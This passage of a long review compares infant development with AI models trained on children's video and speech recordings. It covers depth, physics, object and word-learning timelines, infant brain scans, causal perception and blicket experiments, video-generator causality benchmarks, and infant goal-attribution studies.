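Four-month-olds use a similar cue when they treat two ends that move together as one object. Liang and colleagues put that rule into the labels their network learned from. This network's training did not include the rule, but the fifth step relies on it, since it counts whatever moves together as one thing. Aw and colleagues accept this and compare their model to an infant born with a network design, a learning rule and a few fixed programs for extracting answers, who learns everything else from experience. Such an infant starts with much less than the core knowledge hypothesis proposes, but with more than a network that only predicts.

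The physics test uses pairs of photographs of a hand moving one or two objects on a table. The network receives the first photograph, a patch showing where the hand is in the second, and some unchanged patches from the border. It has to predict that an object moves as a whole, falls when it loses its support, moves with something beneath it, moves when another object pushes it, or stays still when a separate object moves. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the second photograph than to the first.

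### One child's recordings

After training on 868 hours of BabyView, the model followed motion in real videos about as well as specialised programs trained on labels. It judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy and scored close to 100% in most of the physics situations. It outlined objects about as well as one standard system trained on labels, but not as well as the best one.

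Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView. This version scored well below 100% on the physics test, whereas the released V-JEPA 2, trained on far more video, came close to 100% in most situations. So when a model fails after training on a child's recordings, the cause may be its design as much as the recordings. This weakens the argument that Su and colleagues based on their SAYCam model.

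A version of the model trained on 132 hours from a single child aged 9 to 30 months, roughly 13 days of waking life, did about as well on most tasks. Training on the same recordings in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day, made little difference on any task. BabyCL, by contrast, lost much of its accuracy at matching words to pictures when it had to learn from a child's recordings in order. One likely reason is that almost any two frames contain information about motion and depth, while a child may not hear a particular word for days.

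The age-ordered training also probably showed the model each frame many times, rather than once. A full training run uses 200,000 steps of 512 frame pairs each, or about 102 million pairs, but 132 hours of video contain only about 14 million frames. If this run was full length, as the paper says of all its models, it used each frame about 14 times on average, in different pairs.

### Depth, physics, motion, objects

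Aw and colleagues tested nine checkpoints, including the untrained network. For each ability, they took the rise from a floor to the best score at any checkpoint and asked how much training it took to achieve 80% of that rise:

threshold = floor + 0.8 × (best score − floor)

The floor for depth is 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the best score were 95%, the model would pass the threshold at 86%. The next table converts the results into hours of video, at about 950 hours for a full run, and adds the closest findings on infants.

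| Ability | Share of training | Hours of video | Nearest infant finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4.6% | 44 | Sensitivity to differences between the two eyes' views in the first few months |
| Short-term physics | 8.7% | 83 | Support at 4½ months, collisions at 10 months |
| Motion | 17.4% | 165 | No matching test |
| Object segmentation | 69.8% | 663 | Object unity at 4 months |

Aw and colleagues warn against treating this as a clean order of development, because the tests differ in difficulty, scoring and ceiling. For example, depth appears before motion, even though the depth test works by measuring motion between two views. The model can't have learned to compare two movements before it could follow movement at all. More likely, the depth test is easier because the model only has to find which of two points moved less, while the motion test requires it to locate each point to within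 a few pixels.

The physics test is lenient in another way, because a rough prediction passes as soon as it is closer to the outcome than to the starting picture. Aw and colleagues also give a finer score, where d is the distance between two pictures:

graded score = d(prediction, start) / [ d(prediction, start) + d(prediction, outcome) ]

The graded score is 0 if the network predicts no change and 1 if it predicts the outcome perfectly. A model can pass every item on the simple test and still have room to improve on the graded score, so physics would probably appear later in the order if the graded score were used to date it. Object segmentation has the opposite problem, because its score depends on how well two outlines overlap, which can keep improving for a long time. Segmentation also can't be good until the motion measurements it uses are good.

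The percentages are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The early checkpoints fall at 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of training, so 4.6% and 8.7% are estimates in adjacent intervals between checkpoints, and the depth test has at most 164 items. The order of depth and physics could easily reverse, but object segmentation appears late enough that it would probably remain last on these tests.

### The same order as infants?

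At face value, the model acquired these abilities in nearly the reverse of the order seen in infants. It passed the physics test after 83 hours of video but needed 663 hours to pass the object test. Infants perceive a partly hidden thing as one object at four months and respond to the causes of collisions at ten months. According to the core knowledge account, physical expectations depend on first picking out objects.

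However, the infants in Kellman and Spelke's experiment only had to treat two moving ends as parts of one object, while the model has to mark an object's exact outline in a still photograph. The physics figure also combines all five situations, so it can't show whether the model learned about support before pushing, as infants seem to. There is also no accepted way to convert hours of video into months of age.

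The model's own method would allow a closer test. A researcher could show the model a rod whose middle is hidden behind a block, move a patch at one visible end, and check whether the other end also moves in the prediction. Separate results for support and pushing at the same checkpoints would then allow a comparison with infants, who develop these three abilities in a known order.

Aw and colleagues did not test their model for object permanence, which appears in infants at two and a half months. The model takes only two frames, so it has almost no memory, and a failure would not show whether it lacked the memory or the expectation that hidden objects still exist. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a model acquires object permanence early.

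When an ability appears also depends on how researchers test for it. When Aw and colleagues tested the same trained network with a more common method, matching patches with similar encodings, its results fell to about the level of other self-supervised models. With that method, the abilities might have appeared later or in a different order. Similarly, infants pass tests of object permanence months earlier when researchers measure looking rather than reaching.

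### The brain at two months

Brain recordings offer a way to compare development without choosing a task. Aw and colleagues tested how well each checkpoint's internal activity could predict the responses of human and macaque brains to the same pictures. Predictions for the first visual area of the cortex, V1, reached the limit set by noise in the recordings early in training. Predictions for later visual areas, which respond to more complex features, took longer, a pattern Aw and colleagues call an "early-first" trajectory. But the human recordings came from adults, so the result describes how the model came to resemble an adult brain, not how an infant's brain develops.

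The best evidence on infants comes from O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan 130 awake infants at about two months and about half of them again at nine months. The infants saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. Each picture grew larger to hold their attention. The scans of 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds were usable.

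For each brain area, the researchers calculated how similar the activity was for every pair of pictures. They could then compare an infant's table of similarities with an adult's. For example, if an area in adults responds similarly to cats and birds but differently to trees, the same area in an infant is more mature the more closely it matches that pattern.

| Brain area | Correlation with adults at 2 months | At 9 months |
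|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Lateral object area (LO), on the side of the brain | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The ventral cortex already grouped pictures by category at two months, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour and two measures of shape. It also separated animals from other things, with a correlation of 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At every age it grouped the rubber ducks with the animals, which suggests that this grouping reflects an animal-like appearance more than knowledge of what is alive.

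Infants show such distinctions much later in looking experiments. According to *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, they distinguish faces from objects between 4 and 10 months, but don't distinguish between animals, small objects and large objects until about 10 months. The scans show that the information is in the brain earlier, but not that infants can use it.

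The surprising result was in the lateral occipital area (LO), which in adults responds to whole objects and comes before the front part of the ventral cortex in visual processing. In two-month-olds, LO activity in one half of the group hardly matched that in the other half (a reliability of 0.03, against 0.96 in adults), although signal quality was about the same as in the early visual areas. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that categories don't develop step by step along the processing route, because the ventral cortex has them while LO, an earlier area, is still immature.

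The infants' brains therefore only partly fit the model's "early-first" order. V1 is the most mature of the three areas at both ages, but LO doesn't follow the order. Aw and colleagues' comparison covered V1, other early areas and the ventral cortex, but not LO, so we can't tell from it whether their model also comes to match LO late.

O'Doherty and colleagues found that a trained image-recognition network matched infants' brains better than an untrained one even at two months, whether or not it had learned with labels. In the early visual areas, infants' brains matched the untrained network more closely than adults' brains did. But the study included only untrained and fully trained networks. Aw and colleagues had checkpoints from in between, but no infant brain data. Combining the two kinds of data would show whether two-month-olds match an earlier stage of training than nine-month-olds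 do.

The scans also don't show where the categories come from. The infants had already been seeing for two months, though their vision was blurred and they saw little colour. A network can learn similar categories from pictures, so the categories could come from experience, but O'Doherty and colleagues think the brain may be partly prepared for them before birth.

### A thousand days of speech

The timing of word learning is easier to measure, because parents can report each month which words a child understands. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues trained eight models, each on the speech around a different one of these children. *Science* published the study in November 2026, as Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni reported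 in the Russian magazine N + 1.

Each model starts with random values and has two parts. An encoder divides speech into 20-millisecond slices and sorts them into 512 kinds of sound. A second network learns to predict the next sound. The model processes each day's speech in order and, at the end of the day, replays samples of the speech so far, mostly from recent days. This replay imitates what the brain is thought to do in sleep. A word counts as learned once the model has confidently predicted at least 90% of it 15 times in speech it has not yet trained on.

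The models learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds within about 12 to 15 months of simulated time. On a standard list of 649 words, each model's vocabulary grew at nearly the same pace as its child's. The children reached half the list between 12 and 22 months, but the models reached the same milestones within 22 days of them on average.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted three settings for each child using that child's own vocabulary. One was how often the model updates itself. They chose this so that the encoder would settle, after about 100,000 updates, around the age at which the child understood 50 words:

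updates per hour = 100,000 / ( hours of speech heard by that age × number of passes )

Suppose one child understood 50 words after 1,000 hours of speech and another needed 2,000 hours. With 25 passes, the first child's model would get four updates per hour and the second child's would get two. The slower child's model learns more slowly because the researchers gave it fewer updates per hour. They also timed the main phase of word learning to the age at which the child knew half the list, and chose the number of passes that best fitted the child's curve.

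It is therefore hardly surprising that the models learned half the words on the list at the right ages. The rate of vocabulary growth around that point is a better test because none of the settings fixes it directly, and the models matched the children's rate only partly. Much of the later comparison also depends on extrapolation, because parents stopped reporting which words their children understood once the children were 16 months old. The models also received clean synthetic speech, which a program produced from its own transcripts of the real recordings, instead of the recordings themselves.

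Some results don't depend on the fitting. The model of one child, trained on a tenth of the daily speech, learned none of the 649 words in two years. With 30% of the speech it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all of it. Without replay it struggled to learn any words. Raviv and colleagues also found strong agreement between models and children in the order in which they learned nouns. This is evidence of a shared order, because the three settings control how fast a model learns, not which noun comes first. But frequent words probably come early for both. The rule of 15 successes also favours frequent words, because a rare word takes longer to come up 15 times, however well the model predicts it.

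The learning curves look different when they are not fitted to individual children. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) counted every 4,000 hours of training as one year of age. At one year, children recognised few of the test words, although they had more hours of experience than the models. They then improved far faster than the models. Words that were hard for children were only modestly likely to be hard for the models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) describes the same contrast in its title.

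### What a shared order would show

If a better experiment found that a model and infants acquire four abilities in the same order, the match could still be luck. There are 24 possible orders, so a match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The main alternative to infant-like concept formation, however, is that some abilities are easier than others for almost any learner, and some depend on others. For example, a learner has to tell two sounds apart before it can distinguish words that differ only in those sounds.

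The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P( same order, if model and infant learn in the same way ) / P( same order, if they learn differently )

If difficulty alone would produce the infants' order 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a match is almost no evidence that the model learns like an infant. If difficulty alone would produce that order only 5% of the time, the ratio could be as high as 20. The ratio reaches these limits only if a model that learned like an infant would always match.

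Most of the shared orders reported so far are of the first kind. For example, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues found that the brain's association areas represent whole words only in older individuals, and that during training, language models learn representations that appear only in adult brains. Nobody built this order into the models. But words consist of shorter pieces of sound or text, so many kinds of learners might well learn the pieces first.

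Researchers could estimate the denominator of the ratio by training very different networks on the same video. One could fill in missing pixels, another match altered views of a picture, and a third learn from labels. If all of them acquired the abilities in the same order, that order would come from the tasks or the video. If only one matched the order seen in infants, that would be evidence that it learns more like infants than the others do.

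At three and a half months, infants take account of an object's height when it is hidden behind a screen, but they don't do so for objects hidden in tubes until fourteen months. Both cases require the same comparison of heights, so it isn't obvious why tubes should be so much harder. Perhaps infants see fewer things disappear into tubes. Researchers could test this with a model by adding scenes of objects going into tubes to its training video and seeing whether the delay shrinks.

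An order that the designers build in is no evidence about how infants learn. Raviv and colleagues held back word learning until the speech sounds had settled, so their models' progress from sounds to words was partly guaranteed. Mohapatra (2026) explicitly builds in an order in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*. The networks receive pictures and sounds through filters set to an infant's age, and the filters alone reproduce the order in which the senses mature. But the networks also developed a critical period, a stage in which experience has an unusually strong effect, that nobody had built in.

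If a model gained abilities in a different order from infants, that wouldn't prove that the two learn differently. Infants start with blurred vision and can't yet sit up or reach, so their bodies may delay an ability that their brains could learn earlier. The Zero-shot World Model receives sharp colour video from its first training step.

When infants' abilities appear months apart, the gap isn't enough to show that the brain contains separate systems that mature at different times. The Zero-shot World Model learned everything with one network and one training task, yet it reached its thresholds after anywhere from 44 to 663 hours of video. Part of that spread comes from the tests, and infants may still have separate systems.

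## Cause and effect: learning by watching and learning by acting

"Causal understanding" can mean several abilities. One is causal perception, which is seeing one event as causing another, as when a ball hits a second ball and sends it rolling. Another is predicting the effect of an intervention, such as whether the second ball would still move if you took the first one away. A third is experimentation, which is choosing actions to find out what causes what. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. The collision videos on which V-JEPA showed no gain don't directly measure any of them, since they are only used to compare how well a network predicts an ordinary outcome and an impossible one.

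### One recording, two wirings

Suppose a camera films a lamp and a buzzer for a month. Half the time both are on, and half the time both are off. Perhaps the lamp's current powers the buzzer, or a timer hidden in the wall runs both. The recordings would look the same in both cases. Switching the lamp on by hand at random moments would distinguish them, because it would set off the buzzer only if the lamp powers it.

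| How often the buzzer sounds | Lamp powers buzzer | Hidden timer runs both |
|---|---|---|
| When the lamp comes on by itself | 100% | 100% |
| When someone switches the lamp on | 100% | 50% |

In the usual notation, P(buzzer | lamp on) is 1 under both wirings, while P(buzzer | do(lamp on)) is 1 if the lamp sets off the buzzer and 0.5 if the timer runs both. A network that only learns to predict the recordings makes the same errors under either wiring, so a longer recording wouldn't help it tell them apart. Someone who can switch on the lamp needs only a few tries, because if the timer runs both, the chance that the buzzer sounds on five tries in a row is 1 in 32.

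This example follows the interventionist account of causation, which *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) adopts for its work on children. On this account, X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. An ideal intervention must not depend on the things under study and must affect Y only through X.

### Michotte's launching display

Psychologists usually study causal perception with a display that Albert Michotte described in 1946. One shape moves towards a second and stops when they touch, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction. Adults say that the first shape launched the second. If the second shape starts moving half a second after contact, or before the first one reaches it, the impression of causation goes away.

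Kominsky and Carey (2024) review how infants respond to such films in *Infants' representations of michottean triggering events*. By six months, infants used to seeing a launch look longer at a film with a delay or a gap. Infants used to a delay don't look longer at a gap, nor do infants used to a gap look longer at a delay, as if they saw both as the same non-causal kind of event. Paulus puts the age for telling causal from non-causal collisions four months later, so the choice of display matters here too.

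In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether six-month-olds also notice which object is the cause. According to the lecture notes *Detecting Launching*, one group of infants watched a launch until they lost interest, and another group watched the same film with a delay at the moment of contact. Each group then saw its own film backwards. If a red square had launched a green one to the right, the green one now launched the red one to the left.

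Playing a film backwards changes the direction of motion and which square moves first, and it does so for both groups. Let M be what these changes add to looking time, and R what a change of causal role adds. Only a launch has causal roles to swap, so the predictions are:

- launch group: M + R
- delay group: M

The launch group's interest recovered more, which implies that R is above zero if M is the same for both films. M might differ if, for example, infants follow one unbroken sequence more easily than two separate movements. *Detecting Launching* gives another reason for caution, arguing that the infants' ability to tell the films apart doesn't show that they perceive a cause.

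Experiments on speed support the causal reading. If a moving object A hits a resting object B and no energy is lost, B leaves at

v(B) = 2 × m(A) × v(A) / ( m(A) + m(B) )

where m is mass and v is speed. Even if B weighs almost nothing, it can't leave at more than twice A's speed, whereas it can be as slow as you like. Infants aged seven to nine months who had grown used to a launch at equal speeds looked longer when B left three times as fast as A had arrived than when it left at a third of A's speed. With a delay at contact, they reacted equally to both changes. So they don't simply find fast objects more interesting, although they may have learned from experience how fast things move after a bump.

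Infants' causal perception is also patchy. Six-month-olds don't react when two shapes swap roles in an event where one pushes the other along and stays in contact with it. Seven- and eight-month-olds don't react to a role swap when the second shape moves off in a way that the collision alone can't explain. Kominsky and Carey conclude that young infants probably have several independent schemas for particular kinds of event. A network that handled launching but not pushing would therefore be no less general than a young infant.

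### Kicking a mobile

Before they can pick up a toy, infants can learn that their own movements have effects. In an experiment from the late 1960s, a researcher ties a ribbon from an infant's leg to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moves the mobile. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that from about two months of age, infants move more when the ribbon is attached. At five to six months, they move the connected limb more than the others, often within the first minute. Infants move less in a control condition where the mobile moves just as often but regardless of what they do. Recent studies have found the effect harder to demonstrate than the early papers suggested.

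An infant who moves the limb connected to a mobile more than the others needn't have any idea of a cause. One simulated baby comes to do the same by repeating whatever movement came before an effect, without predicting anything. Yiu and colleagues point to behaviour that this rule doesn't explain. Infants keep kicking after they have almost stopped looking at the mobile, apart from a quick glance to check that it still works. They also alternate between kicking and lying still. Lying still gives up the reward for a moment, but it shows whether the mobile would have moved anyway.

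Spisak and colleagues built a small neural network that predicts the results of its own movements. Its five inputs are the activity of four limbs and the mobile's last response, and it outputs 600 muscle commands and a prediction of the next response. When a prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, the program marks that range of movement as highly interesting, and each correct prediction lowers the rating slightly. Training steers the network towards the movements rated most interesting. In 20 simulated runs, the limb connected to the mobile became the most active, though this took over a minute, and activity was higher than in runs where the mobile moved independently. The researchers chose the learning rate that best matched real infants, so the time course is partly fitted to the infant data. Still, the network shows that learning by prediction and learning by acting can be the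 same process if the learner uses its own actions to make predictions.

### Blickets and star machines

From preschool age, children can take part in more direct tests of causal reasoning. In the best-known one, introduced by Alison Gopnik and David Sobel, a box lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on top of it. The experimenter calls these blocks "blickets", and the child has to work out which ones they are but can't tell from their colour or shape.

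Suppose blocks A and B together set off the machine, and the experimenter then tries A alone. Nobody ever tries B alone. If each block had a 30% chance of being a blicket to begin with, and one blicket is enough to set off the machine, the chance that B is a blicket changes as follows:

- after A and B together set it off: 0.3 / (1 − 0.7²) = 59%
- if A alone then sets it off: back to 30%
- if A alone then fails: 100%

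A learner that only counted how often the machine lit up with B on it would give the same answer in the last two cases, but preschoolers are much more likely to call B a blicket when A has failed to light the machine. Choosing which blocks to test also helps. With eight blocks and a single blicket, a child who puts half of the remaining candidates on the machine each time finds the blicket in three tries, while a child who watches someone try the blocks one by one in random order needs 4.4 on average. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) builds on this research to compare adults and language models when they explore actively.

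Yiu and colleagues tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults on a newer version. Participants watched a narrator put stars into the slots of three machines. One machine always produced the same size of star, one produced sizes that matched the slot, and one produced sizes at random. When asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct slot, compared with 33% by chance. The children also applied the rule to light bulbs, which were new to the task. Among those who needed the one correct slot out of twelve to make a bright bulb, 58% found it. The children had only watched someone else operate the machines, so people can learn what an intervention will do by watching others intervene.

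Toddlers seem to depend on seeing a person act to learn how to make something happen. In an earlier experiment that Yiu and colleagues describe, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into one block, which turned on a light, and into another block, which didn't. When asked to turn on the light, they pushed the car into the correct block. If they had seen the car move by itself, they didn't do this, even though they looked towards the light as the car reached the block. They had learned to predict the light but didn't treat moving the car as a way to turn it on. Children don't make that inference from correlation alone until about age four.

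### Videos played backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 video generators using a method modelled on Leslie and Keeble's experiment. It uses 1,232 short clips of real events, each played forwards and backwards. A program adds the same noise to both versions, the generator tries to remove it, and the generator's error serves as the surprise score. A higher error on the backward version counts as correct, so guessing would score 50%.

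A clip can look wrong backwards for reasons unrelated to causes. The researchers therefore had another AI model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, sort the clips into causal ones, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and non-causal ones, such as a car cruising along a road. Their causal score is

accuracy on causal clips − accuracy on non-causal clips

The table gives percentages for four of the generators and for people, who watched both versions and judged which was reversed.

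| System | All clips | Causal | Non-causal | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.2 | −0.2 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2 | 55.7 | 50.2 | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 5.4 |
| People | 79.1 | 85.1 | 76.4 | 8.7 |

LTX-Video-2B was the best generator at distinguishing forward clips from reversed ones, but it did no better on causal clips than on others. Xie and colleagues conclude that detecting time's direction isn't the same as understanding causality, that some generators show early signs of causal understanding, and that all generators are far behind people. Larger and newer generators generally ranked higher.

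But the causal score is hard to interpret. The smallest Wan model scores almost as well as the largest ones, even though it finds the forward version harder in most clips of both kinds. On the 500 clips of everyday scenes, 11 of the 13 generators were right less than 40% of the time, which is far too low to be chance. As with V-JEPA 2.1 on the GRASP collisions, the ordinary version must be systematically harder for them to predict. Causal clips may also contain more events that can't run backwards. For example, a network could learn that a broken vase never reassembles itself, even if it had no notion that the hammer broke it.

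The test also differs from Leslie and Keeble's, in which the reversed event was still an ordinary launch and infants looked longer because the two squares had swapped roles. *YoCausal* gives a generator a better score when the backward version is less likely under the model, so it can't use events that look equally normal in both directions, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. A simple launch is one of these events.

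An older study, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023), came closer to launching but used still pictures. The researchers showed models two balls with arrows for their paths and asked whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A hadn't been there. On their measure of agreement with human answers, individual people scored 0.85 and the best model scored 0.42. GPT-4V always gave the same answer. The models predate 2025, so the result is now only of historical interest.

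### Learning to build towers

If models lack experience of acting, letting them act should help. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes pictures and text. The pictures showed simulated towers of two to four blocks with one block out of place, either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it. One copy of the model learned by trial and error. It gave 16 answers for each picture, such as how far to move the block, and each answer earned a higher reward the closer it brought the block to the best position. Another copy learned from examples of correct answers. Both trained on 10,000 pictures.

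The next table gives the results for copies that had learned to move the top block sideways.

| Test | Trial and error | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the top block (maximum 20) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Judging whether a tower is stable (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.62 or 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Moving a block on the floor sideways (maximum 20) | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The paper gives two figures for one of the scores. If the higher one is correct, trial and error had a clear advantage on that test, but not on others. Both copies mastered their own task but failed when the block started on the floor, which changed only how far it had to move. On photographs of real towers, copies trained to judge stability scored 0.60 with trial and error and 0.59 with examples, both below the human average. In a version with several steps, the model saw the results of earlier moves before choosing a move, but it still didn't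 transfer what it learned, even to the one-step version of the same task.

This is evidence against the idea that any kind of interaction produces general physical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about learning causes. Acting matters most when watching leaves the cause uncertain, but the towers have nothing like the hidden timer, and the picture shows everything that determines whether one will stand. A correct example also gives the model more information than the reward it gets after a wrong guess.

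### Infant tests that video models have yet to take

None of the V-JEPA studies described so far includes Leslie and Keeble's reversal test, the comparison of launches with gaps and delays, or the test of the speed limit. The reversal test would need a counterpart of habituation, since there is no reason to expect a network to respond differently to a reversed launch if it hasn't first adapted to the original. Researchers could briefly train some copies of a network on a launch and others on a delayed launch until the error had halved, then play each copy its film backwards. A larger rise in error for the launch would match the infants' behaviour. The test would also need the control used with the infants, because one film might simply be easier for the network to learn.

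V-JEPA can't take the mobile or blicket tests because it doesn't act. A model that predicts the results of actions, such as LeWorldModel, could take a version of the mobile test if it could also choose its actions. Among models trained only by watching, the Zero-shot World Model has the closest result. It can predict what happens when a hand pushes one object into another, which is a prediction about an intervention, but it didn't have to find out which of several possible causes was responsible.

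### Can a network learn causes by watching?

Researchers in both psychology and AI argue that passive prediction isn't enough. Gopnik has argued for decades that children learn by experimenting, and her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) contrasts children with AI for a general audience. Yiu and colleagues, who include Gopnik, give the argument in more detail. They also state that large language models have very limited causal abilities, but the studies they cite for this date from 2021 to 2024. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that systems which learn purely from observation struggle to distinguish correlation from causation. They propose a system that combines learning from observation with learning from action, with a controller that switches between them, but they haven't yet built it.

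The lamp and buzzer example shows that the argument is valid for recordings in which nobody intervenes, but most video shows people flipping switches, pushing cups off tables and opening doors. If the month of film includes a hand switching on the lamp at random moments, the buzzer follows every time under one wiring and half the time under the other. A network can then reduce its prediction error by learning which wiring is in place. Dupoux and colleagues themselves give this reply some support by describing methods that infer actions from unlabelled video.

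People usually act for reasons. They open umbrellas when it is about to rain, so a network that watches them could learn that rain follows umbrellas. A child who opens one indoors soon finds that no rain follows. Operating the lamp by hand is informative only because the timing of the action doesn't depend on the timer. A learner who acts can choose when to do so independently, but an observer has to happen to see such an action or work out why the other person acted.

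The results with children count against the claim that learners must act themselves. Two-year-olds learned how to turn on the light by watching another person's hand, and older children learned how the star machines worked from a narrator. Infants perceive launches at six months, when they have only begun to handle objects. But the toddlers treated a person's action differently from a car that moved by itself. V-JEPA is not explicitly trained to make that distinction, so it would have to learn on its own that a hand is a special kind of cause.

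The results with models are less decisive. The video generators learned from large collections full of human actions and still did poorly on *YoCausal*. That would count against the reply if the test were a cleaner measure of causal understanding. Trial and error gave the tower-building model no general advantage, but there was little to learn by acting in that task.

Acting can help an artificial network learn only by producing training data. If researchers recorded everything a robot saw and every command it sent to its motors, an identical network trained on the recording in the same order would learn the same things without acting. The disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary video contains enough of the right interventions, and whether a network can recognise them.

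Researchers could test this with films of lamps and buzzers under both wirings. One network would watch films in which a hand switches on the lamp at random moments. A second would watch films in which the hand does so only when the timer is about to. A third would choose when to press the switch. After training, all three would predict what happens in a new room after a few presses at random moments. If the network that watched random presses did as well as the one that chose its own, watching would be enough in this case. If it failed, the reason couldn't be that its films lacked interventions.

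## Agents, goals and preferences: the same videos shown to infants and models

Well before age two, infants treat people's movements differently from those of objects. In their first year, they come to expect that a person who keeps reaching for one toy will continue to reach for it, and that people take short routes to their goals. Researchers have adapted the experiments behind these findings into cartoons that can be shown to both infants and neural networks.

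### A hand, a bear and a ball

Most later work on goals builds on an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant watches a person reach again and again for a teddy bear and never for the ball next to it. Once the infant has lost interest, the bear and the ball swap places. The person then reaches either for the bear in its new place or for the ball, which is now where the bear used to be. Let G be the amount that a change of object adds to looking time, and L the amount that a change of place adds:

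- reach for the ball in the old place: G
- reach for the bear in the new place: L

Infants aged five, six and nine months looked longer at the reach for the ball, so G is larger than L. Infants who had only got used to the hand's path would have done the opposite. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021) report in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve* that many laboratories have replicated the result.

Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) report in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* that five-month-olds in Woodward's research reacted this way to a hand but not to a mechanical claw. This suggests that infants don't just link the bear with whatever touches it. How the hand touches the object also matters. In *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time* (2014), Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward tracked the eye movements of 40 fifteen-month-olds. Some saw an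 actor grasp an object, and others saw her touch it with the back of her hand. Only the infants who saw the grasp reliably anticipated, with their gaze, a movement towards the same goal.

György Gergely and colleagues introduced the other founding design in 1995, with 12-month-olds. Infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large one, and then the barrier was removed. They looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took the straight path, even though the jump was already familiar. Infants who had seen the circle jump from the start with nothing in its way did not show this difference. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) explain both findings with one principle, that agents act rationally unless something interferes, meaning that they act consistently and don't waste effort.

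### Does an infant have to reach first?

Three-month-olds fail Woodward's test and look equally at both reaches. Most infants begin to reach for objects between four and five months, so they may learn what reaching is for by doing it. *Shifting goals* supports this view, citing evidence that infants' own goal-directed actions seem to inform how they see other people's. The best-known evidence is that practice with Velcro mittens helps three-month-olds make sense of another person's reach.

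However, infants learn surprisingly little from the mittens. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) point out that trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. A new concept of what reaching is for should carry over to other toys and to bare hands. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, add that infants may learn from what they discover while holding the toy, such as what a touch causes, rather than from the movement itself. *Goal representation in the infant brain* notes, as evidence against the experience account, that infants also represent the goals of non-human agents whose movements they could never make.

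Woo, Liu and Spelke explained the failure differently. In Woodward's first phase, the bear is always in the same place, so the person might want the bear or whatever is in that place. A three-month-old who considers both equally likely will find the two test events equally odd, so G equals L.

Two experiments tested this. In the first, the objects changed colour and a bell rang when the person touched one of them, so that the reach had an obvious effect. The 20 three-month-olds still looked about equally long at the reach for the new object (21.5 seconds) and the reach for the old one (21.3 seconds). In the second experiment, with 24 infants, the person's favourite object also switched between two places during habituation. For the test, it moved to a third place, where no object had stood before. The infants looked longer when the person reached for the other object, even though the hand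 went to a familiar place.

In a 2023 paper, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues report that infants of this age can learn that a person's goal is a place as readily as they learn that it is an object. So infants who can't yet reach treat reaching as directed at a goal, and can learn what the goal is from a few informative examples. This matters for networks that learn only from video, because video would lack something essential if infants had to reach before they could understand reaching.

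The dispute continues. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) describes two decades of seemingly contradictory results, in which infants needed training in some experiments but not in others. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* reports that recent theories allow for more than one route, through an infant's own actions and through cues such as movement that starts by itself. The switch from places to objects may also be less clear-cut than the usual account suggests. *Exploring 3- and 11-month-olds' understanding of social versus nonsocial goals* (Yuen and Hamlin, 2025) reports preliminary results in which 11-month-olds in one condition looked to the old place in anticipation of a reach there.

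### Six tasks for infants and machines

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark puts these designs, and several related ones, into one format. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested both infants and neural networks on it in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. The agents are plain shapes, without eyes or limbs, that move around a grid seen from above. An agent behaves consistently in eight short clips, then a test clip shows either an expected or an unexpected ending.

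- Preference: an agent always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects swap places, and the agent unexpectedly goes to the other one.
- Multi-agent: an agent always goes to the same object. Then either that agent or a newcomer goes to the other object, which is unexpected only for the old agent.
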